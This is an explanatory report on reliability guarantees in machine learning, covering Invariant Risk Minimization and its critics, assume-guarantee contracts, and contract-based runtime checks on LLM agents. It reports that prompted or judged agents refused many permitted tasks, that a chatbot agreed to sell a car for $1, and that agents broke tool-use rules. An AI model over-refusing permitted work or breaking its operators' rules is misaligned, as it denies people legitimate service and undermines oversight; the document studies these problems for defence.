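"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method, IRM, on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with misleading colors. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The best prediction from color therefore differs between the training environments, while the best prediction from shape is the same.

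| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM's training accuracy was almost 17 points lower than that of standard training, but when the colors changed, it did nearly as well as a model given no color information. On a conventional test set, with the same colors as the training data, it would have looked like the worse method.

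*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes IRM in a simplified model of the data, where some features have a stable relation to the label and others have a relation that varies with the environment. If the observed data are a linear mix of these features, IRM finds the right solution when there are more training environments than varying features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on varying features. Colored MNIST has two training environments and only one misleading feature, but photographs vary in background, lighting, camera and much else, and few datasets come from that many distinct sources.

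Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for nonlinear data, a model can nearly satisfy IRM's objective and look almost perfect on the training environments, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model when the test environment is different enough. If the misleading relation reverses, the model's accuracy is close to zero. A good score on the IRM objective therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will work in a new environment, although the theorem doesn't show that training would find such a flawed model.

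Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, made the experimental criticism in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, each time holding back one environment for testing. No method beat carefully done ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. When they tuned each method on data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%.

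On Colored MNIST, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy over the three choices of test environment, and ordinary training averaged 52.0%. IRM did clearly better, with 70.2% to 58.5%, only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned both methods on data from the test environment. Choosing settings such as λ with validation data from the training environments favors a model that uses color. To choose well, developers need labeled data from the new environment, which the stronger contract was supposed to make unnecessary.

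Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report weaknesses in IRM. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that the practical version does not reliably achieve the intended invariance, and *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes its advantage "in the wild" as limited. Researchers continue to use IRM for comparison, partly because it is so well known, as *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) acknowledges. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to shortcuts in text classification. IRM and related methods were mainly meant for classifying images and tables, and *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) notes that earlier work had not adapted them to fine-tuning models that generate text.

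*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that ordinary training on pooled data is not the best choice when the correct answer to the same input differs between environments. A model that is also given each input's environment can then do better. This approach is nearly the opposite of IRM's, because the model adapts to the environment instead of ignoring it.

### What Bottou changed by 2023

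In *Intelligence artificielle*, his slides for a 2023 lecture at the Collège de France, Bottou reported "disappointments" with IRM and similar methods. These methods sometimes improved results slightly on real problems, but only after finicky tuning. He concluded that their objectives are too hard to optimize reliably.

Bottou turned to the features a network learns. Ordinary training tends to drop a feature when others do the same job on the training data, even though the dropped feature might be the one that still works later. For example, if a cow detector has learned to use grass, training may not keep a feature for horns. His group's method trains a network, finds a weighting of the examples on which its features do badly, trains again with those weights to force new features, and keeps both sets. On Camelyon17, a medical imaging benchmark where the best published accuracy was 74.7%,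 give or take 7.1 points, he reported that every training method, including ordinary training, worked robustly with these features. He suggested that rich features might matter more than invariance and said this was "worth checking", but such features come with no guarantee.

Bottou kept the DeepVisotron slogan in the slides, now as evidence that statistical guarantees are brittle, but dropped the word "contract", abstention, and the three methods from 2015. He emphasized understanding how a system works more than before. He argued that a passenger trusts a taxi driver because of a license and a clean record, and can interpret that record because people know a lot about other people. A robot driver's record would be harder to interpret.

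Bottou thought large language models made the problem worse. Nobody has specified what they should do, their tests cover too little, and nobody can be sure the test questions were not in the training data. He doubted that training on everything would get around distribution shift, and he listed a mathematical framework for such shifts among the field's open challenges.

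## Contracts that state their conditions and test them

A guarantee is easier to rely on if it states its conditions and somebody can check them. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" named three approaches that move toward such guarantees: partially specified models, reachability analysis and model repair. They differ in what a user can check once the system is running.

### Three routes from 2016

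A partially specified model makes assumptions about some aspects of the data and leaves the rest open. Amodei and colleagues give a version of linear regression as an example:

y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, where E[v | x] = 0

The input x is a list of numbers, ⟨w\*, x⟩ is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by a fixed weight, and v is noise. The noise only has to average zero at every input, so it may be lopsided, or larger at some inputs than at others.

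If the inputs vary enough, this condition is sufficient to find the weights. The same weights minimize the squared error even if the distribution of inputs changes, because ⟨w\*, x⟩ is the best prediction at each input, however often that input occurs. Suppose a delivery takes 10 minutes plus 2 minutes per kilometer on average, whatever the distance. A firm that learned these two numbers mostly from short trips can still use them when most of its trips are long.

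But the condition can fail. If trips of more than 20 kilometers cross a congested bridge, the noise no longer averages zero on those trips, and the predictions are too low. The firm can't detect this from distances alone, so it has to compare its predictions with actual delivery times. Amodei and colleagues also wondered whether partially specified models could handle more than simple situations.

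They mention a way to estimate a model's error rate without correct answers, by making assumptions about the errors. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. They then disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the questions. Someone who sees only the disagreements can calculate the 10% error rate from them, but only if the errors are independent.

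Reachability analysis lets a system do whatever works best as long as a known conservative policy could still bring it to safety, a condition that software can check at every moment. A drone that descends at 10 meters per second and can slow down by 5 meters per second every second needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. A learned controller may let it dive while it is above that height plus a margin. Once it reaches that limit, a simple program takes over and pulls it up. The check needs only the drone's height and speed, so it works even if the learned controller is bad. But it relies on the stopping distance, which a heavy load could increase.

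Model repair changes a trained model so that it has certain safety properties. For example, developers might require that a model never recommends more than 50 milligrams of a drug. If they can prove this for every possible input, the property doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, and they don't have to test it again once the model is in use. But 50 milligrams may still be the wrong dose for a particular patient.

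Schuler's *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, a dissertation plan with no results yet, proposes contracts for the points where a learned component passes its output to rule-based software. A program can directly check how old a sensor reading is or whether an action follows an explicit policy, but developers need statistical tests or evidence collected offline to find out whether a model's confidence scores are still accurate or whether the data distribution has changed. A replacement model may make different errors even if its output has exactly the same format.

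### Contracts for machine learning code

Programmers can apply Meyer's kind of contract directly to the libraries they use for training models. In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) collected 413 such contracts from questions and answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The most common contracts restricted a single argument of a function or the order of calls, for example by requiring a program to train a model before using it to make predictions. Breaking such a contract doesn't always crash the program, and may just slow it down or make its results statistically invalid.

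In *Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (2023), Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues added 15 contracts to Keras, a library for building neural networks. The contracts caught 259 of 272 buggy programs and raised false alarms on 18 of 257 correct ones. Checking the contracts increased running time by about 15%.

One of the buggy programs was supposed to recognize handwritten digits. It ran without crashing but reached only 9.78% accuracy in training, about what guessing would give. A correct version reached about 99%. One of its three bugs was that the images' brightness values ran from 0 to 255. The new contract on the training function requires the largest and smallest values to differ by no more than 2.0. If they differ by more, the program stops with a message to divide the data by 255.

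A programmer who trains a security camera's recognizer only on daytime images and divides their brightness values by 255 satisfies this contract, but the recognizer may still fail at night. Another of the 15 contracts comes closer to checking the model's answers, because it reports an error if the model gets worse on validation data while still improving on its training data. Validation data, however, usually come from the same collection as the training data, so they contain no night images either. Khairunnesa and colleagues state that they studied the correct use of libraries and did not try to check the reliability of the resulting systems.

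### Assumptions and guarantees

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A states what a component's surroundings must provide and G states what the component then guarantees. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses such contracts for machines with learned parts. A run of the system satisfies the contract if G holds or A fails. The paper's tool calculates a lower bound on the probability that a run satisfies the contract.

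In one case study, a simulated car has to brake before it gets too close to the car in front. It measures the distance with three sensors and uses the median of their readings. The radar's maker guarantees that the radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantee. When both makers' conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate too, whatever the camera's reading is. The researchers proved this with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

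These conditions held in 35% of the scenes, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. They did the same for a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. After 8 hours of simulation, they obtained these lower bounds:

| System | Scenes that needed no testing | Bound from testing the whole system | Bound from proof and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
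| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

For the car, 15 minutes with the combined method gave a better bound than 8 hours of testing the whole system. However, Vin and colleagues assumed in their proofs that the sensor makers' guarantees hold and that full braking slows the car by a stated amount at least 99% of the time.

A high probability that a contract holds can be misleading, because "A implies G" is true whenever A is false. Suppose A holds in only 10 of 100 runs and G fails in all 10. The contract still holds in the other 90 runs, or 90% of the time. A user also needs to know how often A holds, and how often G holds when A does.

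The probability also depends on the chosen mix of scenarios. Suppose a car's distance estimate is always accurate in the 35% of scenes that the proof covers and accurate in 90% of the others. It is then accurate in 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9 = 93.5% of all scenes. In a rainy region where the proof covers only 5% of scenes, this falls to 90.5%, or lower if rain also makes the remaining scenes harder. The proof holds for any mix of weather, but the overall figure is still a weak contract in Bottou's sense. The distribution it depends on is at least written into a program that others can inspect. The figure also applies only to the simulated car, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

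### Specifying what a language model should do

Most of what people ask of language models lacks a definition as precise as that of distance. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes statement specifications, which describe what a task should accomplish, from solution specifications, which describe how to verify the result. For the task "solve x³ − x = 0", the equation serves as both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it for x.

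Requests in ordinary language often lack both. Someone who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris may want to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but get the flight time between the European cities. The model could ask which cities the person means, or state its assumptions in the answer. Stoica and colleagues argue that developers cannot build reliable systems out of several language models without better specifications, because nobody can define what the whole system should do if it is unclear what each part should do.

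Many models can now produce output in a fixed format, but this mostly guarantees the form of an answer. Checking that a reply contains a price doesn't show that the price is right. Stoica and colleagues recall a Chevrolet customer service chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1, and suggest a rule that every offer must be above some minimum. Such a rule excludes one kind of bad result, even though nobody could specify precisely what a good sales conversation is.

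### A contract over an agent's actions

The same approach suits agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, such as a program that issues refunds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks each call before the tool runs. The researchers work at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Sponsio Labs, a company whose open-source software ContrAgent builds on.

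In one example, an agent may issue a refund only after an approval and only up to $42. If it tries to refund $50, ContrAgent blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. A contract can also include an assumption, for example that a policy service provides valid authorization information. If the assumption fails, ContrAgent reports a problem with the agent's environment rather than with the agent, much as Meyer's rule assigns fault between a caller and a component. It also blocks the event, because a contract whose assumption is false is trivially satisfied and would otherwise let the agent continue.

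A language model helps draft the contracts from policy documents, and people review the drafts. The checking uses no model, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same verdict.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The agent should complete the tasks that the written procedure permits and refuse the others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

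| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model made the agent safer, but their main drawback was that the agent also refused permitted tasks. With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks, 68%, because a contract that blocks bad actions doesn't make the agent more capable.

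The contracts did less well on recorded runs of 23 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, flagging only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Correcting ContrAgent's misreadings of the main action's result raised that figure by just 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in what the contracts cover.

A broken contract may also matter very little. On another customer service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the area, but never without breaking at least one rule. Nearly all of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed between 19% and 59% of tasks on all four attempts with no violations.

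The refund contract is more like a sorting routine's contract than a trained model's, because the $42 limit applies to every call, however rare the situation. But a $30 refund to a customer who was owed nothing also satisfies the contract. ContrAgent can check only what appears in the agent's calls, messages and tool results. On the second benchmark, the researchers left out every rule that required facts from the customer database.

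### When checks fail together

A second check can catch errors that the first one misses. If each check misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% still get past both.

ScenicProver combines contracts without assuming that their failures are independent. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both hold with a probability of at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1. This lower bound is 98% for two contracts at 99% each, but it falls to zero for 100 such contracts. For the rule to guarantee that all 30,000 parts of a car work in at least 90% of runs, each part could fail in no more than one run in 300,000.

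In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested how often agents fail together. An earlier version of their framework multiplied the agents' reliabilities, which assumes that the agents fail independently.

They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent did part of a retail or financial task and handed it to another. Ordinary code scored the results. The first agent was always Mistral Small 24B. The second was another copy of Mistral Small, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same company, or Gemma 3 12B from a different company, with 6,000 missions for each. With two copies of Mistral Small, at least one agent failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 (90.0%) of those.

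| Result with two copies | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| Exactly one fails | 47.3% | 4.0% |
| Both fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

If a task needs both agents to succeed, the shared failures make success more likely than the product of their reliabilities. If one agent is a backup for the other, multiplying their failure rates makes the backup look far more useful than it is. The shared failures would also make error rates estimated from disagreements far too low. If the missions had been yes-or-no questions, the two copies would have disagreed on 4% of them, giving an estimated error rate of about 2% when the real one was about 38%.

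Part of the overlap could come from the handoff, since bad work by the first agent can make the second one fail. But in another test, agents worked on the same missions without seeing each other's output. Two copies of Mistral Small still both failed in 83% to 85% of the missions where at least one failed.

Using a different model helped somewhat. The overlap was 73.6% with Ministral and 79.4% with Gemma, though Ministral's figure is lower partly because it failed more often on its own. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that a model from a different company would reduce the dependence further, but they found no consistent evidence for this.

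These are small models that failed more than a third of the time, so some missions may have been too hard for all of them. In a smaller test, Grok 4.5, a stronger model, was the first agent and failed only 1.7% of 1,901 missions. The reported rates imply that the second agent, Mistral Small, also failed every one of those missions, though here too the handoff may explain this.

Developers could fit a statistical model of how the failures depend on each other, but if the model is wrong, more data can make its lower bound less reliable. In a simulation, the fitted model was wrong in a way that data on single agents and pairs could not reveal. Its supposed lower bound was valid in 36% of trials with 250 missions but in only 1% with 2,000, because the extra data made the estimate more precise around the wrong value.

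Bhardwaj and colleagues instead measure how often agents succeed together and calculate the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. Suppose each of three agents succeeds in 60% of missions, and each pair succeeds together in 46.5%. All three could succeed together in as few as 33.0% of missions or as many as 46.5%, and the method reports the lower figure.

They applied this to four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions, allowing for sampling error. Using data on single agents and pairs, the method guaranteed that all four succeed at least 24.6% of the time. Adding data on groups of three raised this to 41.2%. The observed rate was 53.3%. The guarantee holds however the agents' failures are related, but it requires the missions to be independent draws from one distribution. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that the bound does not apply to a different mix of missions,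 a new model version or another arrangement of the agents.
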